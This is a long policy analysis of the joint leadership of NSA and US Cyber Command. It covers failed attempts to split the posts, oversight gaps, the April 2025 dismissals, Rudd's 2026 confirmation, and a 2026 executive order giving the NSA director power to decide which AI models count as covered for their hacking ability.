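Britain has combined spies and soldiers differently. Its National Cyber Force, created in 2020, carries out offensive operations with staff from four organisations. They work "under one unified command", according to the force's 2023 paper *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*. GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to NSA, supplies intelligence; the Ministry of Defence plans operations; the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) contributes its experience in running agents; and a defence research laboratory provides technical help.

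The National Cyber Force has its own commander, who does not run GCHQ. The force says the commander reports to both defence and intelligence because it is a partnership between them. The first commander, James Babbage, had been a GCHQ officer for nearly thirty years. Air Vice-Marshal Tim Neal-Hopes, who took over in October 2023, came from the armed forces. A third commander has since replaced him, but the government had not released the name when The Record published *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force*.

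British intelligence officers and military planners have worked in the same unit since 2020 under a commander with no authority over the rest of GCHQ. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the American argument, that intelligence and military staff will gradually stop working together unless one person leads both organisations. The US could adopt a similar arrangement by putting NSA and Cyber Command staff into a permanent joint force for operations and having a separate director run NSA.

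The comparison has limits, because GCHQ was already used to carrying out attacks. It had attacked Islamic State's propaganda before the force existed, and Cox, a reporter for Vice, found a memo in which Cyber Command asked GCHQ for help with the American campaign against the group. In the United States, by contrast, an attack of that kind generally needs military authority under Title 10. GCHQ also helps to run the new force, so it has less reason to hold back than an American agency would have if it had just lost its link to Cyber Command.

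More importantly, the public accounts don't explain how the force settles a gain/loss dispute, how long that takes or how often it happens. If its commander wanted to wipe the server in the example and GCHQ wanted to keep reading it, he would presumably need agreement from both of the sides he reports to, and no public account explains who would decide if they disagreed.

Its results are almost as obscure. The force carries out operations every day and describes its work as "accountable", "precise" and "calibrated", but The Record found little detail in the 2023 paper on how it applies its ethical standards. *The National Cyber Force* (Steed, 2021) found only one British offensive campaign that the government had acknowledged, GCHQ's campaign against Islamic State, which predates the force. Britain has shown that a joint force can operate for years without sharing a head with the spy agency,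 but it has published nothing that would let outsiders judge whether the force makes better or faster decisions than NSA and US Cyber Command do under one leader.

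## Why every attempt at a split has failed

Britain never created a joint post. American officials have considered ending theirs at least five times since 2013, and each time it has stayed in place. The early argument for keeping it was that Cyber Command couldn't yet manage without NSA. If that was the main obstacle, a split should have become easier as the command grew. Yet in 2025 senior officials reportedly believed separating the two would take up to six years.

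### Five occasions, 2013 to 2025

In December 2013 the White House decided against a split. Alexander was about to retire, the Review Group had just advised Obama to appoint two people, and no law prevented it. Obama's officials had a practical case for keeping one person in charge of both organizations. Cyber Command had begun to create the Cyber Mission Force only that year, so a separate commander would have had few finished teams to lead.

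By 2016 Clapper wanted a split, and so did Carter, who was frustrated with the campaign against Islamic State. Obama agreed, but he announced this on 23 December 2016, with four weeks left in office (Edwards, 2016, *Obama Moves to End ‘Dual-Hat’ Leadership of Cybercom, NSA*). That was far too little time for the phased transition he described, and on the same day he signed Congress's conditions for a split into law. Some of the command's teams were still unfinished, so the armed services committees were probably right that the command wasn't ready.

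The Trump administration took office with no deadline for deciding whether to end the joint post. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked 25 parts of the Defense Department about the post. GAO's *DOD’s Monitoring of Progress in Implementing Cyber Strategies Can Be Strengthened* (2017) reported that as of April 2017 the department had not decided whether to end it. Nextgov's *GAO* (2017), an article about the audit, said the department officially supported a split once the command was mature. C4ISRNET (2017) quoted GAO's finding that the department had no official position on the advantages and disadvantages. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because supporting a split without stating a date did not commit the department to carrying one out.

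According to CyberScoop, officials told GAO that several steps would make a split safer: making Cyber Command a combatant command, bringing all 133 teams to full capability, building a permanent training environment, and formalising agreements between the two organisations, one of which officials had drafted but not approved. The first two steps were complete by the end of May 2018, the month Nakasone replaced Rogers. This was a good time for the administration to act on the list, but Mattis made no decision, and Nakasone reportedly advised waiting another two years.

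Those two years had just run out when Christopher Miller, the acting secretary of defense, tried to split NSA and Cyber Command in December 2020. Trump had lost the election and had about a month left in office. The law requires two signatures. Miller could provide one, and he asked Gen. Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, for the other. Representative Adam Smith, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, wrote to both men on 18 December. Chesney quotes Smith's complaint that the department was acting "without consulting Congress or meeting the conditions required by law". Press reports that weekend said Miller had not formally approved the split but almost certainly would, so the outcome depended on Milley.

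No certification followed. The Record later wrote, without naming Milley, that "military brass" had rebuffed Trump, and DefenseScoop describes a forceful rebuke from some members of Congress as well. Milley had little reason to sign. His term as chairman ran well into the next administration, so he would have had to answer for any failure, whereas Miller would soon be gone. Doing nothing until 20 January would have had the same effect as refusing.

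The 2025 attempt came much earlier in a president's term. Trump's advisers had considered a split during the transition, and his dismissal of Haugh in April left both posts without a permanent head. According to The Record, the White House planned to appoint a new deputy director of NSA, examine the joint post, and then nominate either one officer for both jobs or a separate commander and NSA's first civilian director. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, had promised to end the debate. In June he told senators that "we're maintaining the status quo", though the administration reserved the right to review it.

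By September Hegseth had reportedly given up on a split, and so had Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They apparently issued no memorandum. A White House official told The Record that nobody had made a long-term decision, so the administration had set the idea aside but not formally rejected it.

The attempt failed partly because a split would have been complex, and partly because the administration was pleased with Hartman, the acting head of both organisations, whom the article described as Trump's choice for the permanent job. Trump nominated Rudd instead in December, but the joint post remained. A split would also have needed the signature of Caine, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who had already told the Senate that the arrangement should continue.

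Obama and Miller both acted in the last weeks of an administration, so their failures are weak evidence about what a determined president could do with four years ahead. The 2025 attempt would have been a better test, but the administration gave up before asking for any certification.

### The six-year estimate

The Record reported that Hegseth, Gabbard and Rubio believed it would take up to three years to dissolve the arrangement and another three "to fully reassemble the organizations". Its sources were two people and one current official, all anonymous. The article doesn't mention a study behind the estimate or explain what the work would involve or cost.

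The figure may have come from staff at NSA and Cyber Command, since they know the most about what the two organisations share, and their chief wanted to keep both posts. The article's account of Hartman's prospects is another reason for caution, because either its sources were wrong about him or Trump changed his mind within a few months.

The six-year estimate makes sense only if it includes separating shared staff and systems and replacing what each organisation would lose, as well as appointing two leaders. The Pentagon had Cyber Command running eleven months after Gates ordered its creation, and it became a combatant command less than nine months after Trump's order. Six years is slightly longer than the services needed to build the whole Cyber Mission Force.

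A president could make a smaller change by appointing two heads in the first year, leaving most shared systems in place under written agreements, and separating the rest gradually. Obama's phased plan was roughly like this. If the six-year figure is accurate, it is a reasonable objection to a complete separation, but a much weaker objection to giving each organisation its own head.

It also shows why a president might lose interest. If Trump had started in September 2025, the first stage could have lasted until September 2028, four months before the end of his term, and the second until 2031. He would have managed most of the disruption, while his successor would have received most of the benefit. Any president who starts a six-year reorganisation has the same problem unless he starts early and wins a second term.

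The estimate alone does not show that the two organisations have become harder to separate, because there is no earlier estimate to compare it with. The closest is the Senate Armed Services Committee's expectation in 2017 that a split would need several years of funding, which could describe the same amount of work. If the work has grown, each year of waiting makes a later split more expensive, and the certification rule does not account for that.

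### How much Cyber Command still depends on NSA

Cyber Command declared the Cyber Mission Force fully capable in 2018, but this is weaker evidence of independence from NSA than it sounds. In GAO's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture Would Benefit from Defined Goals and Governance* (2020), defense officials explain that a team reaches this standard when it "can perform its mission as designed". A team designed to use NSA's servers and tools could meet that standard. The declaration shows that the services had supplied the teams and judged them capable, but not whose equipment the teams used.

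The same audit found that Cyber Command had concentrated on creating the force first and had turned to buying systems for it from 2018. In 2019 it announced a plan called the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, which would connect four programmes:

- Unified Platform, which pools data from the military services
- Joint Cyber Command and Control, which gives commanders a picture of operations
- the Persistent Cyber Training Environment, where teams train and rehearse missions
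- the Joint Common Access Platform, from which operators launch attacks

As of August 2020 the architecture was still only a diagram. Three of the programmes had begun before anyone tried to link them, and the command had not set common standards for labelling data, so one system might be unable to search information that another had collected. The launch platform, probably the most important of the four for independence from NSA, began in May 2020, ten years after the command.

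The command also had limited power to buy what it needed. Congress had given it acquisition authority of up to $75 million, but it relied on the military services to acquire the four main programmes. A Senate report warned it not to attempt large purchases because it lacked the capacity and expertise to manage them. C4ISRNET (2020) described the command as "heavily reliant on the tools, personnel and infrastructure" of NSA, though the command was building separate systems.

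GAO published these findings a month before Miller's attempt. Since 2019, Congress had required certification that the command could acquire or develop its own tools, and the findings would have made it hard for Miller to certify that honestly. Smith complained about procedure, but he also had a good case on the substance.

The audit is limited evidence because GAO was examining the command's purchases and did not measure its reliance on NSA. Pandemic restrictions also confined GAO to unclassified sources, so the command may have had secret tools that worked well. The command made progress soon after the audit. According to HSToday, it defined who was responsible for the architecture in December 2020 and approved goals for connecting the systems in September 2021.

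Stronger evidence of change came from Nakasone, who told Congress during the war in Ukraine that the two organisations had come to depend on each other less. Representative Trent Kelly had asked him about progress towards a split. Nakasone added that the decision to separate their infrastructure, made before his time, had been a good one, FedScoop reported. His statement is credible because it weakened his own case for keeping one leader. But FedScoop reports no figures from him, and servers are only part of what the command had borrowed from NSA.

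The command has taken longer to acquire the rest of its systems. Rudd wrote in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA* in January 2026 that the military services would keep supporting the command until its architecture reached full operational capability. The architecture was evidently still incomplete more than five years after GAO found only a diagram. Senators also asked Rudd about NSA's budgets and staff "subsidizing" Cyber Command. He replied that he didn't know the accounting details but would enforce the agreements on reimbursement. In September Matishak reported that the organisations still shared resources and a campus.

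Time alone seems to have done little to reduce Cyber Command's dependence on NSA. The dependence fell for infrastructure because officials decided to build separate systems and followed through, and it has probably lasted longer for tools because the replacements are late. Cyber Command will always need NSA's intelligence, as every combatant command does.

The joint post has probably also strengthened some ties between NSA and Cyber Command. The shared operations centre that Air Force Times described is useful because both staffs have learned to work through it, and Cyber Command can't replace those habits by buying servers. Two heads could keep the centre open if they agreed on how to run it, but they would have to negotiate matters that one officer can now settle with an order.

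### The vote on a Cyber Force

Cyber Command also depends on the military services to supply its people, and many members of Congress think the services have done this badly. In June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed an amendment to create a Cyber Force, a new military service that would be under the Army as the Marine Corps is under the Navy.

The Senate Armed Services Committee rejected a proposal to create a Cyber Force as a new service branch by 14 votes to 13. Nine Democrats and four Republicans voted for it, and ten Republicans and four Democrats voted against, according to Nextgov's *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate* (2026). Earlier that month, a commission run by two think tanks had recommended a new service, estimating that it would cost up to $11 billion to create and have about 33,000 troops, 20,000 of them on active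 duty.

Opponents of the amendment mainly argued that senators should wait for a study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap* notes that Gillibrand had championed the study herself and that the researchers expected to finish it later in 2026. Rounds said he wasn't sure this was the right time, partly because artificial intelligence was changing how the country deals with cyber threats.

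A Cyber Force would not by itself end the joint post, since Cyber Command would still direct operations and NSA would still spy. But it could give the command a steadier supply of skilled people, some of whom might build the tools it has borrowed from NSA. The vote therefore left one of the practical obstacles to a split in place. Rudd had told the Senate in January that he wanted to give the command's newest powers time to work before considering such a large reorganisation.

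Joshua Stiefel, a former House committee staffer who co-chaired the commission, thinks Congress has nearly run out of smaller remedies. According to Nextgov, he told reporters that any further authority for Cyber Command would "take away from the service chiefs". If he is right, making the command more independent will require taking power from the chiefs, who have reason to resist. The committee instead ordered an independent review of whether the command is adequately organised and resourced.

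The same bill would create another joint post, a new under secretary of defense who would serve as both the Pentagon's chief information officer and its principal cyber adviser. The aim is to end friction between two offices that disagree over which is responsible for cyber operations. Many senators evidently still see putting one person in charge as a good remedy for such disputes, which helps explain why they have tolerated a single leader for NSA and Cyber Command.

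### Need, interests and free delay

Operational need explains well why the early attempts at a split failed. Cyber Command had few finished teams in 2013 and was still completing them in 2016, and in 2020 its launch platform was only months old. Need explains the 2025 failure less well, because the officials who gave up on a split reportedly thought it would take too long and distract them from other priorities. The time and distraction involved in a split don't show that Cyber Command would fail without a shared leader.

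By then, Nakasone and other defenders of the single leader had also shifted from arguing that Cyber Command lacked equipment to arguing that one leader could do some things better than two. Fully equipping Cyber Command wouldn't address that second argument, so a split would still have opponents.

The Defense Department's own views were once mixed. In 2017 officials told GAO that the joint post had three advantages: better coordination, faster decisions and efficient use of resources. They also listed five disadvantages. NSA might favour Cyber Command over other commands, enemies might find NSA's tools more easily, and the job might be too broad for one leader. The tasks of military and intelligence staff sometimes conflicted, and employees found it hard to follow how resources were shared.

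Only 14 of the 25 parts of the department answered GAO's questions in full. Lawfare's *Separating NSA and CYBERCOM?* also warned that the report conveyed only the department's perspective. Still, the respondents were insiders describing faults in their own organisation. Rudd has since answered one of their concerns, telling the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had seen no sign in the Pacific that NSA's help for Cyber Command reduced its help for others.

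Some people have an interest in keeping the arrangement. The joint head would lose one of his jobs in a split, and Cyber Command would lose easy access to NSA's help. But most of those who stopped or abandoned the attempts led neither organisation. Smith was a member of Congress, and Milley was a military adviser with no command. Gabbard's office might even have gained influence over an NSA director who was not also a military commander. People with an interest in the arrangement may have had more effect through the advice they gave, since senior officials have to rely on Fort Meade for much of what they know about the two organisations.

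The certification rule explains how the question could stay open for so long. It didn't exist in 2013, so it can't explain that case, but it fits the later ones. Because nobody had to show that one leader was better, Mattis could let the change of command pass in 2018, Milley could wait for Miller to leave, and Hegseth could drop the idea without publishing a reason.

Some members of Congress now treat the rule as stricter than it is. In 2025 Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that "clear criteria must be met before any separation can even be considered", The Record reported. The law requires a certification before a split, but officials may consider a split at any time.

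Officials' ability to put off a decision without penalty is the most convincing of the three explanations for the years since 2018, though delay probably wouldn't have worked without some real need for a shared leader. If Cyber Command had plainly met every condition for a split, officials would have found it harder to keep delaying. They could show how much need remains by publishing which conditions the command has and hasn't met, with the secret details removed.

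## Who can check or remove the officer who holds both posts

One argument for splitting the posts is that a separate NSA director could refuse a request from Cyber Command or report it to the secretary of defense. Supporters of the joint post reply that many people outside Fort Meade watch the officer who holds it. How well they can substitute for a separate director depends on how much they see and how secure their own jobs are.

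### What each overseer can see

The joint head's nearest overseers are his superiors. In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Rudd said that the assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy supervises Cyber Command, while the under secretary for intelligence and security and the director of national intelligence oversee NSA's spying. Only the secretary of defense, his deputy and the president have authority over both organisations. They can stop an officer who exceeds his orders, but they cannot protect against orders that are improper.

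Members of Congress are more independent, though they rely on the executive branch for most of what they know. The armed services and intelligence committees also overlap. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2026), the record of Rudd's second confirmation hearing, lists the chairman and top Democrat of the Armed Services Committee as ex officio members of the Intelligence Committee. Other senators, such as Rounds and Angus King of Maine, belong to both committees. But officials sometimes tell only the Intelligence Committee's two leaders about a secret activity. Its chairman, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, asked Rudd to brief all the members instead, and Rudd agreed.

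The secretary of defense must notify Congress of certain cyberattacks. *Notification Requirements for Sensitive Military Cyber Operations and Cyber Weapons*, which Congress passed as part of the defence act for fiscal 2018, gave the secretary 48 hours after a "sensitive" operation to report it in writing to the armed services and appropriations committees. The original text, which Congress has since amended, defined these as operations intended to have effects outside places where US forces were already fighting. Because the notice comes afterwards, members can't use it to stop the operation it describes, though they can object to the next one.

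The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court deals with NSA's work but not with Cyber Command's attacks. Its best-known task is approving the programme under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, through which the government collects foreigners' communications with the help of American technology companies. Wyden (2026), in *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights*, told senators that the court approves the programme as a whole and does not review individual targets. The programme had more than 291,000 targets in 2024, over three times as many as a decade earlier, and it also collects the messages Americans exchange with those targets.

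Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wants officials to get a warrant before they search this material for Americans' messages, except in emergencies. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, told Rudd that the government already needs a warrant to target an American and shouldn't need another to search what it has lawfully collected. The judges aren't asked to approve each search, so even if Cornyn is right, they would learn little about how a joint head used the results.

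Inspectors general can look more closely. NSA has its own, and the Defense Department's inspector general can examine both organisations, which would let that office follow a matter from one to the other. But inspectors general can only recommend changes. According to Wyden, an inspector general urged the FBI to keep a simple spreadsheet of its most sensitive searches of section 702 data, and the bureau refused. The president can also dismiss them, as Trump did in January 2025 when he removed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others without the 30 days' notice to Congress that the law requires.

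The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews how counterterrorism programmes affect Americans' rights, is in worse condition. The board has five seats, and Trump dismissed its three Democrats in January 2025. That May, a federal judge ruled that two of the dismissals were illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The dispute was still before an appeals court in November 2026 (James, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

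By April 2026 the board had no quorum and only one member, a former official from Trump's first administration. Its staff could still publish reports, and a report that month backed the section 702 powers, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The report may be sound, but the board had no other members who could write a dissent.

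### One break-in, two labels

American operators who get into a foreign phone company's network and hide there could be collecting intelligence for NSA or preparing an attack for Cyber Command. The work looks much the same for months, but whether it is labeled intelligence collection or attack preparation affects who hears about it.

| | Intelligence collection | Preparation for a military operation |
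|---|---|---|
| Supervisor in the Pentagon | Under secretary for intelligence and security | Assistant secretary for cyber policy |
| Director of national intelligence | Oversees it | Has no command over it |
| Main committees in Congress | Intelligence | Armed services and appropriations |
| Usual reporting | A continuing duty to keep the committees informed | A briefing every quarter |
| Surveillance court | Involved only where the law requires its approval, as under section 702 | Not involved |

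The military label is broad. The exemption Congress affirmed in 2018 from the covert-action rules also covers preparations for a secret military operation in cyberspace, according to the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. The president or the secretary of defense must authorise the operation, and it must be part of an approved military plan, deter or defend against cyberattacks, or support "information related capabilities", a phrase that could cover a great deal.

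Calling an operation military doesn't hide it from Congress, but each committee may learn about only part of it. The intelligence committees might know that NSA was reading the phone company's traffic, while the armed services committees might know that Cyber Command was planning to shut the network down. Neither would necessarily ask whether NSA had picked the company because Cyber Command wanted it as a target.

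Splitting the posts would leave these labels in the law, but it would give a second official an interest in which label is used. A separate NSA director would have some reason to object if Cyber Command used the military label for what was really spying, since spying is NSA's job. Under a joint head, lawyers may still object, but they advise an officer who answers for both organizations and can choose the more convenient label if his superiors approve.

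### The dismissals of April 2025

On 3 April 2025 the Pentagon relieved Haugh of both posts and removed Wendy Noble, his civilian deputy at NSA. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NSA Director, an Air Force General, Fired with No Cause Stated* reports that the Pentagon's chief spokesman thanked Haugh for his service and gave no reason. An anonymous official told the Associated Press that congressional leaders got no explanation either, according to WORLD's *Trump fires NSA director, deputy*.

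The day before, the far-right activist Laura Loomer had met Trump and urged him to dismiss both of them, as she confirmed to the Washington Post (Nakashima, Strobel and Schaffer, 2025). DW reported that she then took credit for the dismissals (Hubenko, 2025). Her account and the timing are good evidence that she asked for the dismissals, but weaker evidence that her request was decisive, because Trump may have had other, undisclosed reasons.

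OPB (2025) reported that Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrats on the two intelligence committees, criticised the decision that night. Warner later called it "politically motivated" and said such firings suggest that loyalty matters more than competence. He worried that intelligence officers would stop reporting things their superiors didn't want to hear.

A president can remove an officer from these posts at any time, without showing that the officer did anything wrong. Congress can question the decision and the Senate can reject a successor, but neither can reinstate the officer.

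### Eleven months without a confirmed head

Because one officer led both organisations, a single dismissal left both without their leader on the same day. NSA also lost Noble, its second-in-command. Hartman, until then the deputy at Cyber Command, took over both organisations. According to The Record, the administration did not name a new deputy director of NSA until August, when it chose Joseph Francescon, a former intelligence analyst.

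Lawfare's *MAGA's NSA Purge Will Get Messy* predicted that Haugh's removal would be "extremely damaging" to both organisations and to relations with allies. Some damage is visible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described NSA as "shaken" by the firing. The agency has lost nearly 2,000 staff since Trump's return, according to Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026). But many of them left because of the administration's wider effort to shrink the government, and a confirmed director might not have prevented that.

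Operations didn't stop. Intelligence Online credits NSA with a part in successful targeting operations in Venezuela and Iran. DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command, engaged in war with Iran, gets new commander* (2026) reports that Cyber Command was already supporting the war with Iran when the Senate confirmed Rudd.

The vacancy did more obvious harm to accountability. For eleven months Hartman led both organizations without Senate confirmation for either post, and for part of that time he was Trump's expected choice for the permanent job. An acting head who hopes for a nomination has a strong reason not to refuse the president who would make it, though nothing public suggests that Hartman bent to political pressure.

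### Rudd's confirmation

Because the job covers both organisations, Rudd had to answer questions from two committees, Armed Services on 15 January 2026 and Intelligence on 29 January. He told the Armed Services Committee in writing that he had "limited familiarity" with the safeguards on section 702.

At the second hearing, Wyden asked Rudd whether he would insist on a judicial warrant if someone directed him to target people in the United States. Rudd replied that he would carry out NSA's foreign intelligence mission within its authorities and all applicable laws. Wyden called this "about as vague as anything I've heard" on the subject. When Wyden asked about warrants for searching section 702 data, Rudd said he would need to look into it.

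Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, then explained why a promise to follow the law might not be enough. Some of the limits on spying on Americans are in executive orders and NSA's own rules, not in statutes. A president could change them in secret, which might make something "manifestly unethical and improper" lawful. Ossoff asked whether Rudd would promptly tell the committee about such a change. Rudd promised to obey the law and to let the committee do its job. When Ossoff pressed him for a fuller written answer, Rudd said he would look into the question.

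Ossoff had asked Rudd only for a promise to inform the committee, and Rudd didn't need to know how NSA's systems worked to give one. In fairness, Rudd had never worked at NSA, and nominees often avoid commitments on matters they haven't yet studied. He did promise to be candid with policymakers and to stand up for staff if anyone targeted them unfairly. But in *Nomination of Lt. Gen. Joshua M. Rudd*, Senator Wyden told colleagues that Rudd had also refused to pledge not to secretly violate the public limits on NSA surveillance.

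Wyden also objected that Rudd lacked experience in signals intelligence and cyber operations. The Record reported that he placed a hold on the nomination in February, which prevented the Senate from approving it by unanimous consent, the usual method for this job. He had also placed a hold on Haugh's nomination in 2023, to make NSA disclose whether it was buying Americans' location data and browsing records (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Places Hold on Nomination of Lt. Gen. Timothy Haugh*, 2023).

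This time John Thune, the Republican majority leader, bypassed him. Senators voted 68 to 28 on 9 March to advance Rudd's nomination and confirmed him the next day, according to Nextgov's *Senate confirms Josh Rudd to lead NSA and Cyber Command* (2026). In *Cotton Statement on Confirmation of General Rudd* (2026), Senator Tom Cotton called Rudd "a war hero" and accused Democrats of endangering troops by delaying his confirmation.

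The joint post made this vote harder. Wyden's questions about surveillance concerned the NSA job, while Rudd's combat record mostly qualified him for the command. A senator who wanted him as commander but not as director of NSA couldn't vote that way. The long vacancy also made him harder to reject, because both organisations would have gone even longer without a confirmed leader.

### One officer to hold responsible, one officer to replace

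Supporters of the joint post can still argue that it makes oversight easier for elected leaders. If a Cyber Command attack goes wrong or NSA collects something it shouldn't, Congress knows whom to summon, and that officer can't blame the head of the other organisation. A president who finds that the officer has abused his position can remove him from both posts at once.

That last advantage is also the critics' main worry. The power to dismiss a general protects the country from an officer who ignores the president, but it makes matters worse when the president wants something improper, because replacing one officer gives him a new head of both the country's largest spy agency and its cyber forces. Since June 2026, choosing that officer has also meant choosing who decides which AI models count as covered frontier models.

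Giving NSA and Cyber Command separate heads would not have protected Haugh from dismissal. Trump dismissed Haugh and Noble on the same day, and he could have dismissed two directors just as easily. But he would then have had to find two people willing to do what he wanted and get the Senate to confirm both, or else rely on two acting heads. Either head could have refused an order that needed both organisations, or told Congress about it. This is a modest protection, and it would be weaker if a president chose both heads for their loyalty.

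A joint head's supervisors are just as easy to replace. In June 2026 Bill Pulte was acting director of national intelligence, and Cotton had cancelled the confirmation hearing of Jay Clayton, Trump's nominee for the permanent post, according to *Wyden on Delay of Clayton Nomination Hearing*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. So one of the officials who oversee NSA had not been confirmed for that post either. Members of Congress and judges are the only overseers a president cannot dismiss, and they depend on his officials for information.

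The accountability argument is therefore good for misconduct that comes from Fort Meade but poor for misconduct that comes from the White House. Supporters would have a better case if Congress required the president to explain to both sets of committees why he removed a joint head. The dismissals of the inspectors general show that a president might ignore such a rule, but the committees would still know that he had broken it.

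### Is there evidence of misuse?

There is no public evidence that anyone who has held both posts, including Hartman as acting head, has used NSA and Cyber Command together for domestic political ends.

The known abuses are of other kinds. NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records began before the joint post existed. Wyden says officials have abused searches of section 702 data for years, but he mainly blames the FBI. Rudd told the Armed Services Committee that Cyber Command is "legally and operationally precluded" from domestic missions, though it can support civilian agencies that ask for help.

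A troubling recent episode involved the joint head's supervisor, Gabbard, who was then director of national intelligence. The day before Rudd's hearing in January 2026, she appeared at an FBI raid in Fulton County, Georgia, which Warner linked to Trump's complaints about the 2020 election. Warner said that either she had kept a foreign intelligence matter from the committees or she was lending her office to "a domestic political stunt". He didn't accuse NSA or Cyber Command of taking part. Ossoff said only that the president's use of federal law enforcement for "personal vendettas" raised a reasonable fear that someone might abuse NSA's powers too.

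How reassuring the lack of evidence is depends on who has been able to look. The Review Group, which warned about unchecked surveillance in 2013, had access to classified material and found no abuse aimed at domestic political activity. But the joint post was only three years old at the time.

Outsiders can't always find out what the government believes the law allows. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the surveillance court renewed its approval of the section 702 programme on 17 March 2026, and that the ruling was still secret in late November, when the privacy group EPIC was suing for its release. Wyden says he has asked several administrations to declassify another legal matter that affects Americans' privacy, and none has agreed.

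Secrecy hides small misuse better than large misuse. A large programme against domestic opponents would need many analysts, engineers and lawyers over several years, and one of them would probably object or leak, as Snowden did. A few searches for a politician's foreign contacts might involve only a handful of people. Inspectors general or the intelligence committees could find those searches in classified records and still be unable to tell the public. The clean public record is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that a joint head has run a large political operation, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

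## The AI powers given to these officials in 2026

Rudd had led NSA and Cyber Command for less than three months when Trump gave him a role in AI policy. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, makes the NSA director responsible for deciding which AI models are good enough at hacking that the government should see them early. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a White House task force on AI.

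Neither man runs an AGI project. Private companies build the most advanced American models, and the order doesn't let Rudd tell a company what to build or when to release it. Clayton's task force works mainly through voluntary agreements with those companies.

### How a model comes to be "covered"

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests of how well AI models can hack. They are the Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. Outsiders don't know what the tests involve. Testers might, for example, give a model a copy of a well-defended network and measure how far it can break in without human help.

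The agencies must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order requires the director of NSA to make "such a determination" after consulting the head of CISA, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. He may disregard their advice, but he still answers to the secretary of defense and the president.

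The phrase "such a determination" is ambiguous because it follows a sentence about setting the threshold. It could mean that the director decides how high the threshold is or which models pass it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) takes it to mean that he judges individual models. In the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, treats the threshold as a job for all three agencies and focuses on the director's power over when to share results with AI developers. The difference would matter if, for example, the Treasury wanted to cover only a few models and NSA wanted to cover many.

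The order calls for a framework that is voluntary for developers, even if their models are covered. A developer can ask whether an unfinished model will be covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will also get it early. These partners are meant to include organisations that can use the model to protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

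The government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to the other trusted partners, so its lead over the public can be longer than 30 days. For example, if a company gives a model to the government on 1 March, to its partners on 31 March and to everyone else on 30 April, the government has it two months before the public.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, and said he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI who reportedly led the opposition to that draft, said the shorter period would let companies take part "without delaying new model releases".

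Under the last part of section 3, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 to make companies get permission before a release, but this doesn't affect their powers under other laws. Defense One (2026) reported that the administration imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic later in June, forcing it to pull back the release of its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The administration has since lifted the restrictions. The government can therefore interrupt a release, but the order doesn't give Rudd the power to do so.

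### A judge of hacking tools who also commands hackers

As director of NSA, Rudd decides whether a model is dangerously good at hacking. He also leads Cyber Command, whose forces could use such a model to attack foreign networks. He might therefore want to cover more models than the risk justifies, because developers may offer him covered models early.

He could also be torn over whether to disclose the flaws a model finds. Suppose that during the 30 days a model discovers a weakness in a router that both American hospitals and the Chinese military use. If NSA tells the manufacturer, the company can release a fix for the hospitals, but the Chinese military will probably install it too. If NSA keeps quiet, Cyber Command may be able to use the weakness in a war, but the hospitals stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. This resembles an intelligence gain/loss decision, except that part of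 the loss falls on Americans who don't know about it.

The order partly addresses this by creating a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes with the help of companies. The Treasury leads it, in consultation with NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The Treasury has no hacking force, so it has less reason than NSA to keep a flaw secret. But the order doesn't require NSA to report every software flaw that turns up when it tests a model, and the clearinghouse can't arrange fixes for flaws it doesn't know about. The order also doesn't mention the government's existing procedure for deciding whether to disclose such flaws.

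Splitting the leadership of NSA and Cyber Command would reduce this conflict but not end it. A separate NSA director would not plan attacks, but would still run an agency that breaks into foreign networks to spy on them, and would want good hacking models and undisclosed flaws for that. To remove the conflict, the president would have to let an agency that neither attacks nor spies on foreign networks decide which models are covered. CISA is the obvious candidate among the three agencies that develop the benchmark.

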